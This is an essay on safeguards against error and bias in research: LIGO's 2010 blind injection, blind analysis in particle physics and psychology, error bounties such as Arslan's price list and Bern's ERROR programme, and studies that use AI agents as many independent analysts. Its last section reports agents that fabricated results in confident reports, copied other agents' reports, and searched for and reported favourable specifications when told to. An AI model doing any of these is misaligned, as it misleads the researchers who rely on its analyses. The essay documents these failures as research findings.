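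On 16 September 2010, gravitational-wave detectors recorded what looked like two massive objects spiralling into each other. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* reports that the collaboration alerted partner telescopes, which searched for an afterglow. The scientists calculated that noise would imitate such a signal about once in 7,000 years, and they found no instrumental fault that explained it. They named the event the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. In Nautilus, members of the collaboration recall six months of work on the data and long arguments over the title of the discovery paper.

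An independent committee checked the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

The analysts had found the signal but had got some details wrong. They had identified two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, but the planted signal was meant to represent a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, the collaborations traced both discrepancies to the injection team's old software, which contained an outdated model of the signal and a sign error for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, they recovered the correct details.

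The planted signal tested the whole process, including the software, the people on duty and the final vote. But it was a strong signal, so finding it does little to show how many weak ones the search would miss. Knowing that fakes were possible also affected how people worked. According to LIGO's (2017) slides about the episode, it gave every scientist a reason to doubt their own belief. Those hoping for a Nobel Prize had to consider that the signal might be planted, while those who suspected a fake had to allow that it might be real.

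When LIGO detected a real signal in 2015, its scientists had to make sure it was not another test. Riles, one of the physicists, recalls a colleague slowly asking for confirmation that nobody had injected it.

### Changing the analysis after unblinding

Physicists disagree about what to do if they discover a problem after they have seen the answer. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results (2020)* takes the strict view that an analysis is fully blind only if the collaboration agrees to accept the result without changing any step. A group at the University of California, Irvine, followed a similar rule in a test of Newton's law of gravity. The group had kept the exact mass of one test object secret from itself, and it published its first unblinded result even though it later improved the analysis.

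Klein and Roodman are more permissive. They see no reason to publish a result that researchers know is wrong just because the analysis was blind. They would let researchers continue working after unblinding, provided they report which steps came afterwards. Readers can then judge whether a change had a good reason or merely moved the result closer to what the researchers preferred.

The Dark Energy Survey, which mapped galaxies across about an eighth of the sky, faced this problem with its first three years of data. Cosmologists estimate several quantities from such a map at once, including how unevenly matter is spread, so they can't simply add an offset to one result. The survey instead altered the measured pattern of galaxies:

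$$d_{\text{shown}} = d + m(\theta + \Delta) - m(\theta)$$

Here $d$ is the measured pattern, $m(\theta)$ is the pattern theory predicts for a reference universe, and $\Delta$ is a secret change to that universe. If the change raises the unevenness of matter from 0.80 to 0.86, a true value of 0.78 will look like roughly 0.84. The altered data still resemble a possible universe, so analysts can check whether different parts of the map agree.

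After unblinding, the survey team found that the two most distant of its six groups of foreground galaxies fitted the model poorly, and dropped them from the main analysis. The team disclosed the change, as Klein and Roodman recommend, but the final analysis was not fully blind by the stricter definition.

### Separate experiments and the mass of the W boson

Teams that analyze the same dataset are all affected by any fault in the detector that recorded it. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the LHC, avoid this problem because they record different collisions with detectors of different designs. In 2026 CMS measured the mass of the Higgs boson as 125.065 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.088 GeV. The CMS Collaboration's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?* notes that ATLAS studies the particle independently and that the two experiments could later combine their results. If one detector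 mismeasured the energy of the particles it recorded, the two mass measurements would probably disagree.

Separate experiments can still have errors in common. Four experiments at an earlier collider, LEP, measured the mass of the Z boson. According to *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data (2026)*, the main source of uncertainty in their combined result is the energy of LEP's beam. All four detectors used the same beam, so averaging their results could not remove an error in its energy.

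A blinded analysis can still produce a result that conflicts with theory and with other measurements. The Standard Model predicts the mass of the W boson, a particle involved in radioactive decay, to within about 6 MeV. In 2022 the CDF experiment at Fermilab, which had kept its result behind a hidden offset, reported 80,433.5 MeV with an uncertainty of 9.4. *Status of the W boson mass (2025)* puts this 7.2 standard errors from the prediction. CERN's *CMS Achieves LHC's Most Precise W boson Mass Measurement Yet* gives a later value of 80,360.2 MeV with an uncertainty of 9.9, which agrees with the theory and is 73 MeV below the CDF result.

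In *New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions*, Dumé (2026) writes that the CMS result refutes CDF's. The disagreement alone cannot show which experiment is wrong, but the other experiments' results agree with CMS's. CDF's result differs from them by almost four standard errors, and an international working group left it out of its combined value in May 2026. That decision may well be right, but the physicists made it after seeing all the results.

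If CDF is wrong, nobody has yet shown why. An error of less than one part in a thousand in the energy scale would be enough, and blinding would not prevent it. CDF's new value also fits poorly with its own earlier one, mainly because of the decays that produce muons. *Status of the W boson mass* suggests that only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data might resolve the disagreement.

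Blinding helped in one respect. Analysts who could see that their result was 7 standard errors from the expected mass might have kept looking for mistakes until the gap closed. CDF instead published a surprising result that other physicists could test.

The experiments also depend on theoretical models of how W bosons form and move, which can introduce errors that different detectors share. LHCb, another experiment at the LHC, has tried to separate the measurement from the model. *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb (2026)* reports a trial with two weeks of data from 2017. The team first measured how often W bosons produced muons of each momentum, corrected for detector effects, and only then used theory to calculate the boson's mass. If the theory improves, physicists can redo the calculation without repeating the measurement.

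### Blinding in psychology

Blind analysis is rarer outside physics. In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other fields to adopt it. They argue that, besides reducing bias, it exposes researchers to unexpected patterns that make them examine their theories and methods more closely, and it teaches students to be sceptical of their own work.

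The psychologists Gilles Dutilh, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers proposed blinding as an alternative to preregistration. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* summarises their argument. For example, if a third of the pupils in a study leave the last page of a maths test blank, the preregistered plan may no longer make sense, but any change to it looks suspicious. A blinded analyst can see the blank pages and adapt the analysis without knowing which choice favours the theory.

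Sarafoglou, Suzanne Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers tested this idea in a many-analysts study about religion and well-being, published in 2023. Of the 120 teams, 61 preregistered their analyses and 59 developed them on blinded data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often and changed fewer things when they did. The two methods took about equally long, although the researchers had expected blinding to save time. Fewer departures do not necessarily mean more accurate answers, and the study could not check accuracy because the correct answer was not known.

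In an earlier project led by Dutilh, seventeen teams received 14 datasets on how quickly and accurately people made simple choices. The organisers had changed the conditions between two parts of each dataset, for example by making the task harder, and the teams had to infer what had changed. Their conclusions were mostly similar, though the choice of method made some difference, and many simple methods did as well as complex ones. Blinding let the organisers test the methods themselves, much as the planted signal tested LIGO.

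Blinding can be hard to put into practice. It requires at least two parties: a data manager who alters the data and an analyst who works on the altered version. A large physics collaboration can assign these roles easily and require a committee's approval before anyone sees the result. But a psychologist who ran every session may already have a good idea of how the experiment turned out. If the data are public, outsiders cannot verify that the analyst didn't look at the original file.

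Researchers also have to design the blinding for each study so that it alters the data enough to hide the answer without hiding problems that the analyst needs to see. Klein and Roodman warn that none of their methods works when people select the data by inspecting each case. For example, a psychologist who reads interview transcripts to decide which ones support a theory can work without knowing which group each participant belongs to, but not without knowing what the participants said.

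## Paying people to find errors in papers

A blinded analysis can still contain a sign error, as the muon experiment's did, and someone has to go through the work in detail to find it. A large physics collaboration has its own people for that job. Most published papers get this check only if an outsider happens to take an interest.

Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, argues in Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* that science cannot rely on chance to catch errors. His example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that influenced austerity policies in Europe. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a PhD student, tried to repeat the work for a class assignment and found that a key calculation used only 15 of the 20 countries it was meant to include. This mistake and two others made the conclusions look stronger than they were, although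 Reinhart and Rogoff maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

An error bounty encourages people to look for errors by paying them for each verified one. Technology companies such as Microsoft and Google pay hackers who report security holes in their products. The computer scientist Donald Knuth pays readers $2.56 for every error they find in his books. According to Knuth's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that is one "hexadecimal dollar", since 256 is written as "100" in base 16.

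### A price list for mistakes

The psychologist Ruben Arslan had a typo in the title of his first published paper, and more corrections followed. In *Accounting for mistakes in my scientific work* (2018), he offered a bounty for errors in his own research. His earlier anonymous form for reporting errors had cost him nothing and brought in only one submission, which led to a published erratum. Arslan's *Bug Bounty Program* set aside €2,500 and set a payment for each kind of error.

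| What a reader finds | Payment |
|---|---|
| A typo or an omitted citation | A beer |
| Code that does not run without fiddling | €10 |
| A coding error that changes a number in the supplement | €10 |
| A result that is not robust, for example because a reasonable extra variable would substantially change it | €20 |
| A coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion | €50 |
| A better statistical method that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
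| A coding error that changes a conclusion | €200 |
| A coding error that changes the main conclusion in the abstract | €400 |

The prices depend on how easily people can agree that something is a fault, as well as on how much harm it does. A missing citation can be serious, but whether a paper should have cited something is hard to settle, so Arslan pays little for it and neither side has much reason to haggle. Coding errors earn the most partly because two people looking at the same line of code can usually agree that it is wrong.

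The middle of the list is harder to apply. Suppose the tutoring paper reported a gain of 3.0 points with a p-value of 0.046, and a reader pointed out that adjusting for last year's scores gives 2.0 points and a p-value of 0.10. Arslan could treat this as a lack of robustness and pay €20. The reader could argue that adjusting is the better method and that the effect is no longer significant, which would be worth €100. Arslan would have to choose between the two analyses to set the bounty.

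Other rules limit the cost. Arslan counts a repeated mistake once and pays each person for at most five errors. Only the first person to report an error gets the money, and the next two get a beer. He pays more for errors in preprints than in published papers, because he can still fix a preprint easily. Within two months, he either pays or explains why the reported fault is not an error. He therefore judges disputes about his own work, which may put off critics who expect him to disagree.

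### Five paid critics and one manuscript

In the Red Team Challenge of 2020, Nicholas Coles and three colleagues offered a manuscript they were ready to submit to a journal, and Arslan served as neutral arbiter so that they did not judge criticism of their own work. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, report that 22 people volunteered to criticise it. The organisers drew five at random, one each for the study of emotion, research design, statistics, computational reproducibility and a "wildcard" category. The critics received $200 each, full access to the materials, data and code, and three weeks to find errors in any part of the project.

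They submitted 107 reports. Arslan read these along with the authors' responses and concluded that the reports described 18 different critical issues, five of them major. The major issues were two previously unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation, flaws in the power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), an incorrectly reported test in the supplement, and missing information about the sample.

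*Get your research project reviewed by the Red Team* (2020) quotes the original call for critics, which offered to donate $100 to charity for every new critical problem, up to $2,000. At that rate, 18 issues would have cost $1,800. Arslan graded them instead, at $100 for a major issue, $20 for a minor one about reproducing the results and $10 for anything the authors could easily fix. The donations came to $660, including $500 for the five major issues. Even one adjudicator may struggle to apply a scale consistently. A misreported test in a supplement counted as major here, but would probably earn €10 or so under Arslan's own price list.

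Only about one report in six corresponded to a distinct critical issue. That ratio may understate the critics' accuracy, because several of them may have reported the same problem. Two of the five critics filed most of the reports. The median critic filed 11, so the three who filed the fewest filed at most 33 in total, and the other two filed at least 74.

One of the critics, Lubiana, was a PhD student in bioinformatics who had never reviewed a paper before. In *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)*, Lubiana (2020) writes that the code was better than most he had seen in biology, "But I was being paid to review it, so I had to find something." He felt this pressure even though his $200 did not depend on finding anything. He filed 11 reports, mostly on matters such as clearer variable names, and Arslan judged one to be major.

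Coles and his colleagues held back the manuscript and began a new study to deal with some of the problems. Lakens and Tiokhin point out that the original study would have been much better if the critics had seen the design before anyone collected data. Their only firm conclusion is that the approach is feasible. The project could not show how much the money contributed, because it covered one manuscript and had no comparison group of unpaid reviewers. The critics said the donations did little to motivate them and that they were happy to find problems for decent pay. The organisers had ruled out co-authorship as a reward, because a critic who stands to gain a publication has a reason not to make the paper unpublishable.

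### The ERROR programme at Bern

Elson, Arslan and the metascientist Ian Hussey launched a much larger scheme in February 2024. ERROR, short for Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research, has 250,000 Swiss francs from a University of Bern fund, with about 100 reviews planned over four years. The team selects highly cited papers in psychology and related fields and asks their authors for permission. Authors who agree share their data and code and, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, commit to take appropriate action if the review recommends it.

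The team then looks for a reviewer with the right skills and no conflict of interest. Errors can include faulty code, a mismatch between the code and the text, statistics that do not support the conclusion, and inaccurate citations. The authors can respond to the reviewer's report. ERROR decides how serious the errors are and publishes the whole exchange.

| Payment | Amount in francs |
|---|---|
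| Reviewer's fee | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer's bonus, which rises with the severity of the errors | Up to 2,500 |
| Authors, for answering questions and sharing data | 250 |
| Authors, if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none | A further 250 |

Checking a hundred sound papers would cost up to 150,000 francs before bonuses. That would leave 100,000 francs for bonuses and other expenses, enough for 40 bonuses at the maximum rate.

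The first review examined a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel about a task that measures how people stop themselves from acting. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University rechecked a tenth of the studies in the paper's literature survey. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that he found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked studies and some miscopied values, none of which affected the results. Wessel then asked his trainees to recheck every study in the survey. They found more mistakes but also introduced new ones. Wessel's simulation gave a 96% chance that ERROR's review had missed at least one error. He reported the errors to the journal's editor, who decided they did not warrant a correction.

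The review of a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues had a more serious outcome. The paper compared regions of the United States and concluded that White residents' implicit prejudices and stereotypes predicted disproportionate police killings of Black people, "beyond major demographic covariates". It measured prejudice with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair words and pictures. *Error report for Hehman et al. (2018)* explains that the regression's outcome variable was a difference between two proportions, which did not properly adjust for each region's Black population share.

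Suppose Black people are 5% of the population and 10% of those killed by police in region A, and 20% and 40% in region B. Their share of the deaths is twice their share of the population in both regions, but the difference between the two shares is 5 percentage points in A and 20 in B. The difference still depends on the Black share of the population, so anything else that varies with that share can seem to predict the difference, whether or not it has any bearing on the police.

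In a model that better accounted for the population share, scores for racial prejudice no longer had a significant relationship with the killings, but scores for a stereotype linking Black people with weapons still did. ERROR classified the problem as a major error affecting a core conclusion and recommended that the authors ask the journal for a correction, which ERROR cannot issue itself. Finding the problem took a well-chosen reviewer, because the fault lay in the model's assumptions and rerunning the code would have repeated it.

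By July 2025, the programme had completed four reviews, and only this one had found a major error, according to *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Other reports describe smaller faults. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* concerns a study that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction. The reviewer found that the paper reported 38 predictors instead of 40 and that some of its methods probably made the predictions look too accurate. The conclusions still held because the authors had also tested their models on a separate sample. In *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*, the reviewer repaired old code and reproduced the main results, apart from minor discrepancies in rounding and effect sizes.

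The programme produced four reviews in its first 17 months, well behind the schedule's even pace of about 35. The early reviews were probably the slowest, as the team was still working out its procedures. The programme was still active in 2026, when *Global metascience seminar monitor* (2026) listed an April talk by Elson about it, and its funding runs until January 2028. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues now say its two major goals are to estimate whether paying for error detection is worth the cost and to find out how common different kinds of error are.

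### When checking pays

A checker who cares only about money will take part if

$$F + pB > C$$

where $F$ is the base fee, $B$ is the bonus, $p$ is the chance of earning the bonus and $C$ is the cost of the checker's time. The chance of earning the bonus is lower than the chance that the paper contains an error, because the checker has to find the error and the adjudicator has to accept it. If 30% of similar papers contain a major error, the checker finds 60% of such errors and the adjudicator accepts 90% of those, then $p$ is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 16%.

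If a careful check takes 30 hours and the checker values an hour at 40 francs, the time costs 1,200 francs. Under ERROR's maximum rates, and ignoring the smaller bonuses for lesser errors, the work pays if 1,000 + 2,500$p$ is more than 1,200, so the chance $p$ must exceed 8%. Without the base fee, it would have to exceed 48%. The table gives the checker's average gain or loss in francs.

| Chance of earning the bonus | Fee and bonus | Bonus only |
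|---|---|---|
| 10% | +50 | −950 |
| 30% | +550 | −450 |
| 60% | +1,300 | +300 |

A scheme that pays checkers only when they find errors leaves papers that are probably sound unchecked. Imagine 100 papers, of which 80 have a 10% chance of a major error and 20 have a 60% chance, and suppose checkers always find the error if there is one. About 20 of the 100 papers contain a major error. If checkers can tell the two groups apart, they will examine only the 20 suspicious papers and find about 12 errors. Their reports will show an error rate of about 60%, three times the true rate. About eight errors will remain in the 80 unchecked papers.

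The funder could raise the bonus instead. For a paper with a 10% chance of a major error, the bonus would have to exceed 12,000 francs. The average cost per check would still be only about 1,200 francs. But nine out of ten checkers would earn nothing for a week's work, and few people can afford that risk. A checker who found a minor error would also gain a lot by persuading the adjudicator that it was major.

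A flat fee avoids these problems but does not reward thoroughness. Someone who accepts 1,000 francs and skims the paper for five hours earns 200 francs an hour. A bonus makes extra effort worthwhile only if that effort is likely enough to find an error. If a checker's time is worth 40 francs an hour, ten extra hours are worth 400 francs, so they have to raise the chance of a 2,500-franc bonus by 16 percentage points. If a paper has only a 10% chance of containing a major error, no amount of extra work can raise the chance of a bonus that much. For papers that are probably sound, the organisers have to rely on the checker's conscientiousness, which seems to be what motivated the Red Team's critics.

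Some schemes don't pay bonuses. The Unjournal, which pays for public evaluations of research, said in a comment on *The ERROR project* that it aimed to pay evaluators an average of $450 each, and suggested that they claim bounties elsewhere for any errors they find. Wessel thinks a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year might look for a bug in a paper for $1,000, which is about four and a half days' pay.

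A bounty for replication, as opposed to a check of existing data and code, can also reward weak studies or selective analysis. Suppose a funder paid for every replication that failed to find a significant effect of tutoring. If tutoring really raises scores by three points, a new study with 200 pupils in each group would still fail about 48% of the time. With 50 pupils in each group, the standard error doubles to 3 points, and the study would fail about 83% of the time. The cheaper and weaker study would be more likely to win the bounty. Paying only for successes would again tempt researchers to pick the top row of the tutoring table. To prevent both problems, the funder would have to fix the sample size and the analysis beforehand. A replication grant gives researchers no financial reason to prefer either result because it pays for the work whatever they find, as the hundred-claim project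 did with its $100 payments for reanalyses.

### Consent, hostility and trivial faults

ERROR needs authors' consent, which greatly limits which papers it can examine. By August 2024, authors had agreed to a review for only 17 of the 134 selected papers. Many never replied, and others had lost the data or said that they could not legally share them. The first author to take part was an old college acquaintance of Elson's, and the two chose the paper together. If authors who suspect a problem are less likely to agree, the reviews will make the literature look better than it is. Suppose 40 of the 134 papers contain a major error, and authors agree to a review for two of those and 15 of the other 94. The programme would then find a major error in 12% of the papers it reviewed, although 30% of the selected papers had one.

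The organisers reply that they usually can't check a paper without the authors' data and code, and that researchers are more likely to tolerate the programme if it asks first. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps measure how common errors are. Even without selection, one major error in four reviews is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 81%. Brodeur's project avoided much of the problem by drawing on journals that already required authors to share their files, and it found errors in about a quarter of the papers.

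Consent also affects how people treat one another. Many of the best-qualified reviewers are PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, who could harm their careers by exposing a mistake in a senior scientist's work. A review could also harm a junior author's career. Wessel put forward a paper he had written alone because he did not want to expose a former student who was still looking for a permanent job. Hussey says the team tries to match reviewers and authors so that neither has much more power than the other. The payments to authors are also meant to help, and the team says openly that it expects to find errors in most papers.

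The Hehman review suggests that this approach can work. When ERROR announced the result in January 2025, Hehman discussed the major error publicly, and other researchers praised the response as a model. But Hehman and colleagues had volunteered, so their reaction is weak evidence of how the researchers behind the other 117 papers would have behaved, and those researchers might well have been hostile.

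Critics of bounties also worry that people will collect money for trivial faults, or even create them. One commenter on *The ERROR project* imagined an author who plants a mistake, tips off a friend and splits the reward. Elson and another of the programme's leaders answered that authors cannot nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. The author would also have to damage an important paper and wait years for it to become influential, for a share of a few thousand francs. That answer is convincing for highly cited papers, but it would be weaker for a scheme that covered new preprints, an extension the team has considered.

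Ordinary nitpicking is more likely than fraud. ERROR pays bonuses even for minor errors, which its organisers defend as a way to make checking and admitting mistakes normal. The small payments can also lead to useful results. The Cikara study was not reproducible when its review began, and its authors have now committed to posting clean data and working code. Readers of the attraction study know that a specialist reran the analysis and that its conclusions held up, which is useful even if the only errors were small.

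Whether paying for reviews is worthwhile depends on how often they find important errors. At 2,500 francs per review, the fund's average for 100 papers, a programme that found a major error in one paper out of ten would spend 25,000 francs for each major error found. Elson argues that funders lose twice when research is faulty, because they pay for that research and miss the chance to fund something better. A follow-up project that builds on a false result could easily cost more than 25,000 francs, but the review saves that money only if the people planning the project hear about the error in time.

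Paying bonuses also creates work, because someone has to judge every report, including the ones that earn nothing. Arslan had to go through 107 reports for a single manuscript. In *Moratorium*, the computer scientist Knuth says he will not look at error reports submitted after 25 November 2026 until he has posted updated lists of known errors, because readers with language models now send them faster than he can check them. A random sample showed that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors other readers had already found. Paying only the first person to report an error saves money on these duplicates, but the adjudicator still has to read them.

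## AI agents as many independent analysts

The 164 finance teams spent about 27 years of working time on one dataset. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, ran a similar study with 150 AI agents for $1,558, and the median agent finished its first analysis in 53 minutes. At that price, researchers can run experiments that would be impossible with people, such as giving identical analysts opposite opinions about a question to see whether their answers change.

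### How a study with AI analysts runs

An AI analyst has a workspace where it can open files, write and run code, read the output and try again. The organisers start many copies and give each one the same data and question. The copies still produce different analyses because a language model writes text piece by piece, picking each piece partly at random. An early choice, such as dropping the blank papers in the tutoring data, then affects the rest of the analysis.

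A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are, but setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tried 480 times to have six models from three companies analyse how often a Canadian province reappointed public officials. Runs with identical settings gave different estimates, sometimes even at temperature zero. The code differed in small ways, such as how it sorted tied records or handled missing department names. Most runs found no significant relationship between the number of appointments and the reappointment rate, but a few could have led a reader to conclude there was one.

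The organisers also have to keep the agents from seeing each other's work. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents found other agents' reports on the same computer, and some copied them. Gao and Xiao therefore ran each agent in its own container, a sealed software environment without access to the others' files.

Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand but let each agent decide how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Each agent had at most 250 messages or 60 minutes, and had to submit its code, a report, an estimate with its uncertainty, and a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

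The software logs every step, and a separate AI auditor reads the log. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports about results they had made up. Others recalled the soccer study's published findings from their training data instead of analysing the file. Someone who read only the final reports could easily have missed both problems.

### Telling the analysts what to find

Bertran and colleagues used the soccer data and two datasets whose results were less likely to be in the models' training data. One came from METR's trial of AI coding tools and the other from American election surveys. With the survey data, the agents tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and on two Qwen3 models. Each agent also received one of five personas, which are instructions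 about what attitude to take.

| Persona | Instruction | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Neutral | None | 23% |
| Enthusiastic | Assume that the hypothesis is true, but follow sound practice | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Do the same by any means, and keep the instruction out of the report | 57% |

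Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the audit. The failure rate was 18% for Sonnet 4.5 and 48% for Qwen3 Coder, the weakest performer. The auditor was also a copy of Sonnet 4.5, so Sonnet's lower failure rate could reflect better work or the auditor's preference for its own model's style.

Runs with the strongly confirmation-seeking persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than runs with the sceptical persona, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the coding trial. Most of this gap came from the instruction to search for support, since the sceptical and enthusiastic personas differed only modestly. The audit removed many of the most aggressive searches and narrowed the gap, but did not close it. An agent can try all eight rows of the tutoring table, report the top one, and still describe a sound analysis.

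The auditor also failed to catch some simple mistakes consistently. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent mixed up the direction of its result, for example by declaring the hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way. Bertran and colleagues corrected these errors with a program that compared the sign of each estimate with the prediction, a more reliable method for such a simple check than using a second language model.

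Even with a complete log, someone must work out which choices mattered. Organisers usually sort the choices using a prepared list of decision points. According to Balaji and colleagues, about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the runs in Bertran's study fell outside such a list. Some choices also appear in an agent's code but not in its report.

### One fork and two models' habits

Gao and Xiao ran 150 instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. The agents estimated six yearly trends in the trading of an American stock fund. They first worked alone, then revised their reports after comments from AI reviewers, and revised them again after reading the five highest-scoring reports. The table gives the interquartile range of their estimates at each stage, in percentage points a year, and the analytical choice that explained most of the initial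 variance.

| Yearly trend in | Most influential fork | Variance explained | Working alone | After AI review | After reading top reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | Signed or absolute values | 17% | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted bid-ask spread | Trend in the spread or in its logarithm | 88% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised bid-ask spread | How to weight the trades | 14% | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
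| Trading volume | Dollars or shares | 95% | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | Trend in volatility or in its logarithm | 21% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | Which measure to use | 62% | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The choice between dollars and shares even reversed the direction of the volume trend. Agents that measured dollars found that volume grew about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell about 4.6% a year. Both results can be right because the fund's price rose over the period.

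The fork for market efficiency, whether to use the signed correlation between successive price changes or its absolute value, is less obvious. If a market is efficient, one price change should not help predict the next, so the correlation should be zero. If it moves from −0.10 to −0.05, an analyst who tracks the signed value reports an increase, while one who tracks the absolute value reports a decrease. Among the agents that used this kind of measure, the median trend was −0.6% a year with signed values and +1.6% with absolute values.

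Agents running the same model mostly chose the same method, but the method differed between the two models. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used correlations of this kind, while all 50 Opus agents used a variance ratio, which compares how much prices move over long and short intervals. For the quoted spread, 90% of the Sonnet agents fitted a trend to the spread itself, while 86% of the Opus agents fitted it to the logarithm. For the realised spread, most Sonnet agents weighted every trade equally, while most Opus agents gave larger trades more weight.

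Gao and Xiao later repeated the first stage with 35 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex and Claude Code gave the same median for the quoted spread, a fall of 6.2% a year. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, so the dispersion of the volume estimates fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. A researcher who had run only Codex would have found that nearly all the agents agreed volume was falling. If the researcher had run only Opus, 80% of the agents would have measured volume in dollars, and most would have reported that it was rising.

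### Agents that copy the best-rated reports

After reading the AI reviewers' comments, 42% of the agents changed the measure they used for at least one question, and 44% changed an estimate by more than half a point. But on market efficiency and volume, about as many estimates moved away from the median as towards it, so the spread barely changed. Each agent had received different criticisms, which did not steer the agents in a common direction.

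Four of the five top-rated reports measured price impact from individual trades. After seeing them, 58 of the 60 agents that had used a popular alternative, the Amihud ratio, switched to that method, and the spread of estimates fell by 80%. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, and the volume question supports their explanation. On that question, two of the top reports measured volume in shares, two used dollars and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had considered which measure was better, most of them should have moved in the same direction.

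Copying the top reports made the answers more uniform within each group but not more accurate. Among agents that measured volume in dollars, the spread dropped from 0.25 to 0.007 points, but the gap between their estimates and those of agents that measured it in shares was as wide as before. On market efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used correlations switched to the variance ratio, which the top reports used. Some used signed values and others absolute values, which more than doubled the overall spread.

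The human finance teams also saw highly rated papers before their last revisions, and their estimates also converged. The reason is easier to see in the AI experiment because the organisers could read every agent's code before and after revision. However, Gao and Xiao did not show any agents poor reports with high scores, which would have tested directly whether agents follow the rating or the argument.

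### From a stated belief to a reported result

Miao and colleagues tested a gentler kind of steering than the order to find support. They gave each of 160 agents a short paragraph stating a belief that real researchers hold, and told every agent to "analyze it rigorously using your best statistical judgment". For one question, some agents were given the belief that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others the belief that it strengthens it. The other three questions concerned coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each question had two opposing beliefs, with 20 agents assigned to each.

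On all four questions, the agents' results leaned towards their assigned beliefs. For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human teams whose views were on record. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration researchers differed by 2.8 points, while those of the agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. This shows that a belief alone can produce a gap of similar size, at least in Sonnet 4.6, the model that Miao and colleagues used. Auspurg and Brüderl dispute that ideology caused the human gap, and the agents' results do not prove that it did.

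Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten specifications in each round and reading all its earlier results before the next. It then chose one of its 100 specifications to report. According to the log, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap between their results grew from round to round as they explored different kinds of analysis, and grew again when they chose what to report.

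The tutoring table illustrates both steps. Suppose an agent that believes in tutoring explores the four rows that ignore last year's scores, and a sceptical agent explores the four that adjust for them. The believer's estimates average 2.5 points and the sceptic's 1.65, so exploration has produced a gap of 0.85. The believer then reports its highest estimate, 3.0, and the sceptic its lowest, 1.3. The gap is now 1.7 points, half from exploration and half from selection, and both agents have reported a defensible row.

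The agents' notes contain examples of the first step. Two agents fitted almost the same simple model and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. That is a good reason to change the analysis, but an agent whose position the first result supported had no reason to look for it. The pro-immigration agents also relied more on yearly migration flows, which tended to give positive results, and less on the immigrant share of the population, which tended to give negative ones.

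Most of the analyses passed review. After a round of criticism and revision, an AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses, or 86%, and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. The 86% figure comes from the experiment by Miao and colleagues, though Balaji and colleagues credit it to Bertran's study. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also judged 40 of the analyses, three people to each, and a majority passed 31 of them, or 78%.

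These pass rates are weaker evidence of quality than they seem. The reviewers saw a structured summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, but not the 99 specifications that the agent had left out. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). If it also passed 86% of that sample, two reviewers passing analyses at random at these rates would agree about 70% of the time too. Miao and colleagues use a statistic that corrects for chance in a different way and call the agreement moderate.

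### When a belief makes no difference

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration data and got a different result. They ran Claude Code (this time with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each, then repeated the runs with an opening line telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed many of their methods, but the average estimate for each moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

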